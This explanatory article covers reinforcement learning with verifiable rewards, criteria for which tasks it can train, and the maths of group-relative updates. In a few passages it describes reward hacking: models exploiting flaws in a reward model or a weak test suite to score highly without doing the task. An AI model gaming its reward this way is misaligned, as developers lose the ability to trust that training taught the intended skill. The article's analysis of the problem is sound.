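# Criteria for which tasks can be trained with verifiable rewards, and how well they predict AI progress

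## How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts with an automatic check, and making attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers use it mainly for mathematics, programming and other work where a program can check whether an answer is right. RLVR gave rise to reasoning models, which are language models that write out long reasoning before they answer. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the dominant method for training these models after pretraining. Because RLVR requires an automatic check, several researchers have proposed that how easy a task is to check predicts how well AI will learn to do it.

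### The training loop

Every run starts from a pretrained language model. In pretraining, a neural network processes an enormous quantity of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, pretrained the base of its R1 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Such a model can continue a mathematics question with something that looks like a solution and sometimes is one. It also picks each token partly at random, so the same question asked sixteen times yields sixteen different attempts. RLVR works on that variation, in five steps:

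1. The training program gives the model a task.
2. The model writes several attempts at it.
3. A verifier, meaning whatever procedure scores an attempt, gives each one a reward. In the simplest case this is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters. Attempts that scored above the average of their group become more probable, and those that scored below it become less so.
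5. The program moves on to new tasks, and later returns to the old ones.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, by reinforcement learning alone for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts at each question. That makes about 5.3 million scored attempts, many of them thousands of tokens long. Paying people to mark them all would be slow and very expensive, so the attempts were checked automatically.

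R1-Zero's reward had two parts of equal weight, one for a correct final answer and one for laying the response out in the required format. Neither part judged the reasoning, so a lucky guess received as much reward as a sound derivation. Lucky guesses matter less over millions of attempts, because habits that often lead to right answers are rewarded more than habits that rarely do. But the model has to succeed now and then, because if all sixteen answers are wrong, the algorithm has no correct attempt to reinforce. The quality of the starting model matters too. DeepSeek's first trials, on models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful gains on its competition-mathematics benchmark, while models of 32 billion and more improved substantially.

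### Two tasks in the loop

A problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, illustrates how much the verifier has to do. DeepSeek used the problem for testing, but it used the same kind of grading for its mathematics training problems. A whole number is *b-eautiful* if it has exactly two digits in base *b* and those digits add up to its square root. For example, 81 is 13-eautiful, because its digits in base 13 are 6 and 3, and 6 + 3 = 9. The task is to find the smallest base with more than ten such numbers.

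Solving it takes some number theory. Let the digits be *u* and *v* and their sum *s*. Then *ub* + *v* = *s*², and subtracting *u* + *v* = *s* leaves *u*(*b* − 1) = *s*(*s* − 1). So *s*(*s* − 1) must be a multiple of *b* − 1, which is the starting point of the worked solution in Random Math's *Problem 14*. If *k* different primes divide *b* − 1, there are 2^*k* − 1 suitable values of *s*. Three primes give seven values, which is too few, and four give fifteen. The smallest number with four different prime factors is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, so the base is 211. LIVE by Po-Shen Loh's *2024 AIME II Problem 14* lists the same answer.

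The verifier checks only the final answer. The instructions tell the model to put that answer in a box, and a short program extracts it and compares it with the answer key. Suppose that three of sixteen attempts end in 211, several end in 210 because the model forgot to add the one back, and the rest go wrong in other ways. Only the three correct attempts earn a reward. If the model also tended to reread the question in those three, training makes it a little more likely to reread questions later, although nobody told it to.

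For programming, the verifier is a test suite. In one of DeepSeek's examples, the model must write a program that takes *K* cards from the bottom of a stack and places them on top in the same order. With five cards numbered 1 to 5 and *K* = 3, the output should be 3 4 5 1 2. The verifier runs the program on prepared inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones, so any program that passes earns the reward, regardless of how it is written. A program that moves cards from top to bottom instead prints 4 5 1 2 3 and fails. But the same faulty program prints the right output for the second sample input, where six cards read 1 2 1 2 1 2 and *K* = 2. If that were the only test, the verifier would reward the mistake and the model would learn it. DeepSeek trained on problems with larger sets of hidden tests, which covered speed as well as correctness.

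### Imitation and human ratings

Developers had two established ways of improving a pretrained model before RLVR, and they still use both. One is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write or collect good answers and the model learns to reproduce them token by token. For the AIME problem, this would push the model towards one derivation, whereas RLVR rewards any derivation that ends at 211. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that imitation limits a model to the level of its examples, and that written solutions tend to leave out the reflection and checking a solver needs. Its evidence is R1-Zero, which had no worked solutions to copy in this stage of its training and still went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. This result strongly supports the claim that imitation is unnecessary for learning to solve such problems. It is weaker support for dropping imitation altogether, since R1-Zero's reasoning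 was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and DeepSeek put some supervised fine-tuning back in to make the final R1.

The other way to produce a reward is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses and say which they prefer, a second neural network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares two questions. One asks for an explanation of opportunity cost in economics, which has no single correct response, so scoring a response means judging its clarity, accuracy and completeness. The other asks for the sum of all primes below 20, which is 77, so a program can score a response by checking for that number.

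A reward model only approximates what people want. During long training, the model being trained tends to find errors in the reward model and exploit them to earn high scores without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. For this reason, DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of its reasoning training. In the last stage of training R1, it used preference-based rewards for general helpfulness, but only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking. Simple checks also have flaws, as the card problem shows, but a developer can read a test suite and add the missing test, which is much easier than finding and fixing a flaw inside a neural network.

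RLHF and RLVR use the same training algorithms but get their rewards from different sources. This difference has since blurred in commercial training. In *Lecture 5*, a 2026 lecture that accompanies the textbook, Lambert describes current training as a mixture of verifiable rewards, rubrics (written lists of grading criteria) and other signals. He says the clean division is a teaching device and is rare in practice.

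### Asymmetry of verification

RLVR is worthwhile when checking an attempt takes much less effort than producing a good one. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, made this the central idea of his July 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. The asymmetry of verification is the gap between the effort of solving a task and the effort of checking a proposed solution. Some of Wei's examples are easier to check than to solve, and others are harder to check than to solve.

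Sudoku has a large gap. Filling the grid means trying many candidates against the constraints, while checking a full grid means confirming that no row, column or box repeats a digit. Wei puts some far bigger jobs in this group as well: a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. (That is true of what a visitor sees. A security flaw or a slow loss of data would escape the same visitor.)

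Other tasks take roughly as much work to check as to solve. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers more or less requires adding them again. Some data-processing programs are similar, because understanding someone else's code well enough to trust it takes as long as writing new code.

Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet in a few seconds, such as Wei's example, "Eat only bison and broccoli", but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Checking every factual statement in an essay may also take longer than writing it.

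### Preparing a task so that a program can check it

Wei points out that work done in advance can widen these gaps, as in the AIME problem. Without an answer key, a checker who receives "211" has to establish that base 211 works and that none of the 209 smaller bases does, which amounts to solving the problem. With the key, the checker only has to compare two numbers. A test suite similarly makes it easier to check code that would be tedious to read. Somebody has to write the key or the tests, but only once, and the verifier can then score any number of attempts.

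Preparation does not always make every answer easy to check. Wei notes that a list of famous players would help with the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", but a correct answer might be missing from the list, and the checker would then have to look it up.

Developers can also change a question to make its answer easier to check. Part of DeepSeek's logic data for reinforcement learning came from programming problems converted into puzzles with a definite answer. The 22,000 science questions in its reinforcement learning data were all multiple-choice, with four to eight options, so the verifier only had to match an option. Multiple choice makes checking trivial, but choosing among listed explanations is an easier and narrower task for the model to practise than finding one. A random guess will also be right at least one time in eight.

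Answer keys have a further limitation, which is that the developer has them during training but the user usually lacks them afterwards. The essay *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes problems that need such privileged information to check a solution, such as competition problems, from problems that come with everything needed for the check, such as Sudoku. RLVR in mathematics mostly relies on privileged information. It trains models on problems whose answers somebody already knows, in the hope that the skill carries over to problems whose answers nobody has supplied. Problems that come with their own check don't require this transfer, because a program can keep proposing and checking solutions to such a problem until one passes, even if no human has ever solved it.

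### How the method arrived

Rewarding correct answers is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning, and researchers applied the method to language models before it had a name. Lambert traces it to the "self-taught reasoner" (STaR) line of work and other research from 2022 and 2023, which used known answers to improve a model's written reasoning. Lambert also cites VinePPO, which trained on school and competition mathematics with a reward of one or zero. Those methods did not reach the scale of later ones, or they improved mathematics and code but weakened the model's other abilities. Lambert reports several signs that base models were also too weak until about 2024.

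OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), attributed the model's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think on each question. The announcement did not explain how OpenAI scored the model's attempts.

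The name came two months later, from a group centred on the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models and training data. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) replaced the reward model in the standard RLHF set-up with a verification function. They trained on about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems with known answers, and half were instructions with a constraint that a program could test, such as a limit on the number of sentences. In their largest model, this final training stage raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 59.9 to 67.3, while most other scores changed by a point or two. Adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward gave worse results than using the verifiable reward alone.

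The group first planned to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". Lambert explains that "verifiable" fits better because it is broader, and many tasks have no single true answer. For example, many different programs can sort a list correctly, and a test can verify each of them.

DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, describing the training in detail and letting anyone download the model weights. Other companies and academic groups soon released similar models. By the end of that year, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said it gave so much capability for its cost that laboratories diverted to it computing power they had meant for pretraining.

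The R1 papers also describe tasks that the method did not yet cover well. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because judging whether a proof is correct is much harder than checking whether a number matches the answer. It did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took too long, and R1 improved little on its predecessor in that area. It had no reliable reward for writing. Guo and colleagues nevertheless expected machines to surpass people at any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively, however hard people find it. That leaves open what counts as effective evaluation, how many valuable tasks allow it, and whether a task that fails the test today can never be trained this way or could be once somebody builds a verifier for it.

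## The criteria as proposed and the predictions attached to them

Several researchers have proposed criteria for which tasks suit training with verifiable rewards. Some sets of criteria cover only how the model's output is checked, while others also cover the resources each attempt takes or how well the model must perform before training starts.

### Forerunners

The central idea is older than language models. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) that a system can build up and keep knowledge "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself". He was criticising the hand-built knowledge bases of the time. A database might contain "Birds have wings" but have no way to test it, so people had to find and fix the errors, and the system could never grow beyond what they could monitor.

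Sutton's examples came from games. Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, tested each possible move by searching through the positions that could follow, but it could not test the formula it used to score those positions, which people had tuned. A system can therefore verify its choices at one level while relying on what it cannot verify at another. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, assessed and improved its own scoring. Outside games, even simple facts are hard to verify. In a companion note written a day earlier, Sutton (2001) pointed out that "there is a book on the table" is easy to write down, but verifying it involves the sights and sensations of picking the book up.

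Sutton's principle is stricter than what RLVR requires, because people supply the answer keys in RLVR. OpenAI's advice to its customers is closer to current practice. In December 2024 the company announced reinforcement fine-tuning, a service that let outside developers train its reasoning models on their own tasks. OpenAI described it as most useful where a task can be "easily graded against the 'correct' answer" and accuracy matters, as in mathematics, science, law, healthcare and finance. According to *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, developers had to supply training data, validation data and a definition of a "grader", OpenAI's term for a verifier.

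The announcement did not say who decides what is correct. A later guide for developers, OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, sets a test for this, along with four other conditions:

- Qualified experts who work independently, with the same instructions and information as the model, should arrive at the same answers.
- One of the available graders must be able to score the task.
- The model's scores before training should lie between the minimum and the maximum, because otherwise the algorithm has no better and worse attempts to tell apart.
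- The model must already succeed sometimes.
- A lucky guess should not earn a high reward. OpenAI suggests replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones.

A companion page, OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases*, adds that a smooth score trains better than a pass/fail stamp, and that developers should guard against reward hacking. (OpenAI is now winding the service down and has closed it to new users.)

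Two of these conditions, that the model sometimes succeeds and that it has room to improve, depend on the model as much as on the task. A task can become trainable because a new model starts to solve it occasionally, even if the verifier hasn't changed.

### Wei's five criteria

Wei's essay of July 2025 turned this kind of advice into a general law. Under verifier's law, the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* breaks verifiability down into five properties:

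1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what good solutions are.
2. Fast to verify: checking any given solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to a single problem by how good they are.

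Wei's main reason is that a neural network can learn the most from a task with these properties, since training can run for many steps and each step provides a lot of information. Wei also cites past benchmarks, most of which were easy to verify and which AI has so far solved.

Most benchmarks don't meet the fifth criterion, which is that solutions to a single problem can be ranked, because they mark each answer only as right or wrong. Wei points out that averaging these marks over many examples produces a continuous score, but that score ranks models, not solutions to one problem. If one model gets 70% on a test and another gets 60%, the scores show that the first did better overall, but not which of two wrong answers to the same question was closer to correct.

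The essay also leaves "proportional" imprecise, because Wei gives no unit for ease of training and no weights for the five properties. The law therefore does not specify whether a task that has four of the properties but completely lacks the fifth is slightly harder to train or nearly impossible.

### Karpathy's three conditions

In *Verifiability* (November 2025), Karpathy reached a similar view from economic history. He argues that someone forecasting in the 1980s which jobs computers would change should have asked whether the work followed fixed rules that a programmer could write down, as typing and bookkeeping did. For AI, he thinks the most predictive question is whether the work is verifiable, because that determines how far a model can "practice" it. The practice environment has to be resettable (the model can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an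 automated process can score any attempt).

Two of Karpathy's conditions are about attempts at the task, which Wei's list does not cover. But "rewardable" is a weaker condition than Wei's objective truth and low noise. For example, Karpathy counts the time people spend watching videos as a verifiable target. A program can measure viewing time exactly, and a model can learn to increase it, although people may disagree about whether the resulting videos are good.

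Karpathy predicts that AI will progress rapidly on verifiable tasks, such as mathematics, code and puzzles with correct answers, and may surpass the best human experts. He expects slower progress on creative and strategic work and on tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense. Models can improve at such work only through imitation or transfer from other training.

### Amendments from 2026

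In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, considered a case that seemed not to fit the idea. Models had improved slowly at computer use, meaning the operation of ordinary websites and applications, even though it is easy to check results such as whether the right item was ordered from Etsy. Patel's explanation is that a domain must also have "grindability", meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that behaves the same way every time.

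Programming has this property because a thousand agents can each receive an identical copy of a software project and try to add the same missing feature. They cannot all practise on Amazon's checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build copies of Gmail or Slack for practice, but Patel says this is labour-intensive.

Computer use is an imperfect test of the idea, because Patel names other possible causes of its slow progress. Models see a smaller amount of good visual data in pretraining, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. The stronger examples are building a business, winning court cases and helping a candidate win an election. An election has a definite, public result, but an attempt takes months in the real world, and nobody can rerun the campaign a thousand times with one decision changed to learn which decision mattered. Grindability,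 like verifiability, can improve with preparation, and Patel expects rapid progress in computer use once models can themselves build faithful copies of applications.

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes a narrower category in which progress had been faster than expected. These are software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need little "novel ideation", meaning that they require only ideas already on the internet. Greenblatt measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. Greenblatt estimated that in March 2026 the best public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks, about 20 times their horizon on the task suite of METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Greenblatt had expected a ratio of about 4.

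These figures are estimates from demonstrations and personal trials. In two of the trials, Greenblatt gave a system of AI agents software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was low quality. On an AI research task that depended more on finding good ideas, they made a few days to a little over a week of progress.

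Greenblatt's explanation is that developers can use an easy check in training, and the model can also use it while working, by writing tests, running its program against them, fixing what fails and repeating. A bad decision then rarely ruins the project. Greenblatt thinks models are much better at tasks they can check themselves than at tasks that only the developer can check during training. The further drop in performance on tasks that are hard for anyone to check seems much smaller. If so, much of the success on verifiable software comes from checking during the work, as Sutton's principle would suggest. Verifier's law does not account for that part, because it is about ease of training. A comment on the forum version of Greenblatt's post explains the longest tasks differently, saying that they are easy to split up and delegate to workers who know little about the whole.

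In a 2026 interview with the investment firm Sequoia, Karpathy also pointed to the labs' choice of what to train. Dubach reports in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that Karpathy said users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing". The same model could restructure a 100,000-line code base and yet advise someone to walk to a car wash. The playbook's other example is the jump in chess ability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which it attributes to the data the lab trained on. Chess games were as easy to check before that change as after it. Verifiability can thus indicate what a lab could train a model to do, but a forecaster also has to know what the lab has decided to train.

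### Keles's objection

Wei's essay ends by recommending a blog post by Alperen Keles, who has since argued that verification is not enough as a general principle. Keles reasons that if models get better at a task the more verifiable it is, they should be able to solve any perfectly verifiable task completely. Prime factorisation is a counterexample, because a proposed list of prime factors can be checked by multiplying them and comparing the product with the original number, yet finding the factors of a very large number is so hard that cryptography depends on that difficulty.

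Keles replaces the slogan "Verifiability is the Limit" with "Verifiable Progress is the Limit", arguing that a task is hard to learn when checking an answer doesn't show "how wrong" it is. Factoring is an example. The number 8,051 is 83 × 97. The guess 7 × 1,151 gives 8,057, which is off by only 6, but neither factor is close to a correct one. A learner who tried to bring the product closer to 8,051 would get no closer to the solution. In chess or programming, however, comparing two attempts shows which choices worked better.

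Wei's fifth criterion, a graded reward, partly addresses this objection. Factorisation has no graded reward, so its difficulty does not refute a claim restricted to tasks that meet all five criteria. It is a problem for the shorter claim that AI will solve everything solvable and easy to verify. But the lack of a graded reward cannot be the whole explanation, because competition mathematics lacks one too and models learn it well. Keles also says that factorisation has no known patterns for a learner to exploit, which goes a little too far, since the best known algorithms do much better than trying every divisor. A lack of patterns would be a property of the task itself, so improving the verifier would not change it.

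Keles raises a separate doubt about the objective truth criterion. Two people testing the same software would write different tests because they have different ideas of what it should do. A proof checker can confirm that a program satisfies a specification, but somebody still has to decide whether the specification describes what the users wanted.

### How the lists compare

The table takes Wei's five criteria as the baseline.

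| Proposal | Shares with Wei's five | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton, 2001 | The general emphasis on checking | The system does the checking itself |
| OpenAI, 2024 and later | Objective truth, low noise, graded reward | The model already succeeds sometimes and has room to improve |
| Karpathy, 2025 | An automatic check that can score many attempts | The model can start again and make many attempts |
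| Greenblatt, 2026 | Fast and cheap checks, tests that are good enough to rely on | The model can use the check while working; the task needs few new ideas |
| Karpathy, 2026 | Verifiability in general | A laboratory chooses to train on the task |
| Patel, 2026 | Verifiability in general | Attempts can run in parallel in a repeatable simulator |
| Keles, undated | Graded reward | The task contains patterns to learn |

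Everyone on the list requires a check that takes little or no human labour per attempt. Their additions to Wei's five criteria mostly concern things other than the check, which suggests that the five are an incomplete guide to what will be easy to train, even if each is correct.

### Six tasks under Wei's criteria

Wei explicitly rates only one problem, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one, and says it meets all five criteria. The other ratings below are judgements based on Wei's definitions, made on the assumption that developers have prepared an answer key for the mathematics and a test suite for the software. The fact-checking task is to list the false statements in an essay, and nobody has prepared a list in advance.

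| Task | Objective truth | Fast | Scalable | Low noise | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly; ignores faulty reasoning | No |
| Packing 11 hexagons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by size |
| Repairing software | Partly; people differ on code quality | Usually | Yes | Partly; tests miss some faults | Partly, by tests passed |
| Operating a computer by screen | Yes, if the goal is specific | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly, by steps completed |
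| Fact-checking an essay | Mostly | No | No, if people do it | Partly; checkers miss errors | Yes, by errors found |
| Testing a diet | Partly; people must agree on which outcomes count | No, it takes years | No | No; people differ and break the diet | Yes, by health outcome |

Graded rewards, one of the proposed criteria, may help training but are not required. R1-Zero made its large gains on the AIME, a mathematics competition, with an all-or-nothing reward for correctness.

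Computer use, by contrast, scores nearly as well as competition mathematics, but Patel found that progress on it had been much slower. A reader would not have predicted this from the five columns alone, because they omit the main obstacle Patel identifies, which is the resources each attempt takes.

Software repair is weakest on the noise criterion. METR (2025) examined the work of early-2025 AI agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that functioned correctly but that the projects could not easily use because of problems with test coverage, formatting or general quality. A verifier that only runs the tests would give such code full reward. The sample is small and the agents are now old, but a better model does not by itself make the tests check for these problems.

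The two tasks at the bottom do badly for different reasons, which a single verifiability score would hide. A diet trial is slow and expensive, but a large enough one would give a usable answer. Fact-checking is cheaper, and a developer could make it quick to score by planting known errors in essays. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy- and hard-to-verify to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. One commenter on that post expects AI to automate the expensive-to-verify tasks much sooner than the other hard ones.

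Even in the hexagon problem, checking a packing doesn't show whether a smaller one exists. A program can confirm that the 11 hexagons fit without overlapping and measure the hexagon around them, which is enough to compare two packings. A search system such as Google's AlphaEvolve can therefore set a record that everyone accepts without anyone knowing whether it solves the problem as worded.

### Three claims of different strength

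Discussions of verifier's law often run together three predictions, and evidence for the weakest of them does little for the strongest.

The weakest prediction is that verifiable tasks improve sooner than others. Karpathy's forecast is an example. Because it describes a tendency, one slow verifiable task such as computer use does not refute it. A broad comparison would refute it if judgement-based tasks improved just as fast as verifiable ones from similar starting scores. If verifiable tasks did improve faster, the reason would still be unclear. Laboratories may put more money and data into them, as Karpathy's 2026 remarks suggest, and then the forecast would be right even if the same investment in other tasks would have worked equally well. Transfer between tasks could also hide a real difference in how easily they can be trained. If practice on mathematics also improves a model's essays,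 for example, the gap in improvement will be smaller than the gap in trainability.

The claim that ease of training is proportional to verifiability is stronger, and testing it requires measuring both. Ease could be measured by the number of attempts a model needs to raise its pass rate from 20% to 60%. To vary verifiability, an experimenter could keep the task fixed and make the check return the wrong verdict more and more often. A steady rise in the number of attempts needed would support the claim. If the number barely changed until the check was wrong in, say, a third of cases, and training then failed, verifiability would matter as a threshold and the claim would be false. The claim would also fail if two tasks had equally good checks but one took a hundred times as much training as the other. Patel's account of coding and computer use suggests that such pairs exist. A defender could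 count the ease of making attempts as part of verifiability, though Wei's five definitions do not include it.

The strongest claim is Wei's belief that any solvable problem with all five properties "will be solved in the next few years". A single solvable problem that met the criteria but stayed unsolved past that period would refute it. The claim also goes further than proportionality, under which even the most trainable task could remain beyond any model for decades.

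"The next few years" has no exact end. If it means five years from the essay, the deadline is July 2030. "Solved" is also ambiguous. For a single problem like the hexagons, it can mean finding one answer, and Wei points out that overfitting to such a problem does no harm because the method doesn't have to work on any other. For a class of tasks such as software repair, "solved" must mean reliable success on new cases, and someone has to set the success rate that counts as reliable.

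### "Possible to solve"

The greatest difficulty is the condition that a task be possible to solve. Some such condition is necessary, since training cannot produce a correct answer to a problem that has none. But if the only evidence that a task was possible is that AI eventually solved it, the claim cannot be proved wrong, because any task that stays unsolved can be dismissed as impossible.

The strength of the claim depends on what "possible" means. If it means only that a solution exists, the claim is extremely bold. Every whole number above 1 has a prime factorisation, so factorising a number of any size would count as possible, however long it took. If it means that a solution can be found with a realistic amount of computing, the claim is more plausible, but for most open problems nobody knows whether that condition holds. A third meaning is close to OpenAI's rule that the model must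 already succeed sometimes, which is easy to check by sampling many attempts before training and counting the successes. The claim then means little more than that training makes occasional success reliable, and it excludes the problems no model has ever solved, which are what make Wei's prediction interesting.

The claim can be tested if there is evidence, independent of the AI's success, that a task is solvable. For example, a person who multiplies two secret primes and publishes the product knows that it has factors. That puzzle lacks a graded reward, so it can test only Wei's shorter statement. Software replication is a better test of the full claim. The task is to build a replacement for an existing program without seeing its code, and tests compare how the two programs behave. The original shows that people could write such a program, and the share of tests passed provides a graded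 reward. Greenblatt reports that AI systems seem especially good at this kind of work, which makes it a favourable case for Wei, so a clear failure there would be stronger evidence against the claim.

The testers would also have to choose the tasks, the required level of success and the deadline in advance, and rate the tasks on the five criteria before seeing how models perform. Otherwise, the results may influence the ratings. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* warns that a task may look "unverifiable" partly because of what current models are good and bad at. If raters call a task hard to verify because AI does badly on it, verifiability and progress are guaranteed to correlate. Finally, somebody has to make a serious attempt at each task, since a problem that no laboratory has tried gives no evidence about whether training would work.

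Greenblatt's forecast comes closer to this standard than Wei's because it gives a date, a success rate and a scale. Greenblatt predicts that by the end of 2026 AI systems will have a 50% time horizon of "years to decades" on reasonably difficult software tasks in the easy-to-verify category, with a far shorter horizon at 90% reliability. But a defender could still explain away a failed project by deciding afterwards that it had needed new ideas.

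## Theoretical reasons why each criterion should matter

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei expects verifiable tasks to be easy to train because they allow many gradient steps (adjustments of the model's parameters), each with a lot of signal. The essay does not define "signal", but the update rule behind most RLVR training provides a definition that can be used to work out what each criterion contributes.

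### The group-relative update

The rule is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and DeepSeek used it to train R1. For each group of *G* attempts at one question, the rule converts the rewards into "advantages":

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and the size of the change depends on the size of the advantage. If 3 of 16 attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.19 and the standard deviation is 0.39, so each right attempt has an advantage of 2.08 and each wrong one has −0.48. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

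*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves an exact version of this for pass/fail rewards. The update from one question is the average difference between its right and wrong attempts, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With *k* right attempts out of *G*, that multiplier is √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*. For *G* = 16, it is 0.5 when half the attempts are right, 0.24 when only one is, and zero when all are right or all are wrong. Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, which squares the multiplier. A question with one right attempt then gets about a quarter of the weight of an evenly split question, compared with about half under GRPO. The division therefore helps with hard questions, but it cannot help when no attempt succeeds.

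How often a group contains both outcomes depends on the pass rate *p*, the share of the model's attempts that are correct. All *G* attempts succeed with probability *p*^*G* and all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*G*, so a group teaches something with probability

1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*

With 16 attempts per group, the chance that a group changes the model is almost 100% at *p* = 0.5, about 15% at *p* = 0.01 and about 1.6% at *p* = 0.001. At *p* = 0.001, the model has to write about 1,000 attempts for each group that changes it. The formula is symmetrical, so a question the model gets right 99% of the time changes it as rarely as one it gets right 1% of the time, which makes the last step to high reliability slow as well.

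Real datasets contain many problems that a model nearly always or nearly never solves. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 math problems, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's success rates over 64 attempts at each problem. With groups of 16 attempts, 32% of the problems would produce no update. Larger groups would lower that share, but the model failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded in all 64 on 7.2%.

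### Partial credit on hard problems

Wei's fifth criterion, a graded reward, matters most where successes are rare. Suppose a model passes all ten hidden tests of a programming problem once in a thousand attempts. Under pass/fail scoring, it learns nothing from 98.4% of groups of 16 attempts, because every attempt in them fails. Now suppose that the reward is the share of tests passed, and that 30% of attempts pass five tests while nearly all the others pass none. Over 99% of groups then contain attempts with different scores. Training can make the programs that pass five tests more common, and some variations on them may pass all ten.

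Li and Shi (2026) state in *RLVP* that when all attempts in a group have the same final outcome, the model can learn only from differences in partial credit. Partial credit is therefore useful only if the model's attempts already reach different stages of the task. For example, using ten tests instead of one doesn't help if every program in the group fails to compile.

Li and Shi argue that progress is often hard to judge in practical work, such as resolving a billing dispute by telephone, but that a program can easily recognise some bad moves, such as calling outside business hours. Penalties for bad moves also make rewards differ within a group. But they cannot replace a reward for success, because the easiest way to avoid every penalty is to do nothing.

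Partial credit must also rank attempts correctly, and rewarding near misses in Keles's factoring example would not do that. GRPO makes ranking errors worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If half of a group scores 0.50 and the other half 0.51, the advantages are about 1 and −1, the same as if half had scored 0 and half 1. A graded check that puts close attempts in the wrong order can therefore push the model strongly in the wrong direction.

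Wei's averaging of pass/fail results over many examples ranks models rather than individual attempts, so it can't replace partial credit. If a model makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 questions, with a pass rate of 0.001 on each question, the average over all 16,000 attempts is a fairly smooth measure of the model. But GRPO compares attempts only with others at the same question, and about 984 of the 1,000 groups contain no success, so every attempt in those groups gets the same score.

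### Noise and objective truth

GRPO works the same way whether the verifier rewards correct proofs or long answers, because its formula contains only rewards. Training can therefore run without objective truth, but developers need it to know whether the training is teaching what they intended. Without an agreed standard, there is no fact about which rewards were mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) points out that even in mathematics the standard involves a choice. A right answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive if the aim is valid reasoning, but not if the aim is only the right answer.

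Once developers have fixed a standard, they can describe a verifier's errors with two numbers. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers it accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If its errors depend only on whether the answer is right, the pass rate that the training program observes is

observed pass rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *p*

The first term is the same for right and wrong attempts, so subtracting the group mean removes it and leaves the true signal multiplied by TPR − FPR. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses this to derive a condition for GRPO. If TPR exceeds FPR, right answers become more common. If the two are equal, training drifts without direction. Training makes the model worse only if the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

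This condition is easy to meet. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of the public tests for TACO, a set of programming problems, on programs written by a 4-billion-parameter model. The tests accepted every correct program and about 12% of the wrong ones, so TPR − FPR was 0.88. Yet 64.5% of the accepted programs were wrong, because the model wrote many more wrong programs than correct ones. By the formula, training with these tests should still work as long as the errors are random, since a correct program is about eight times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one.

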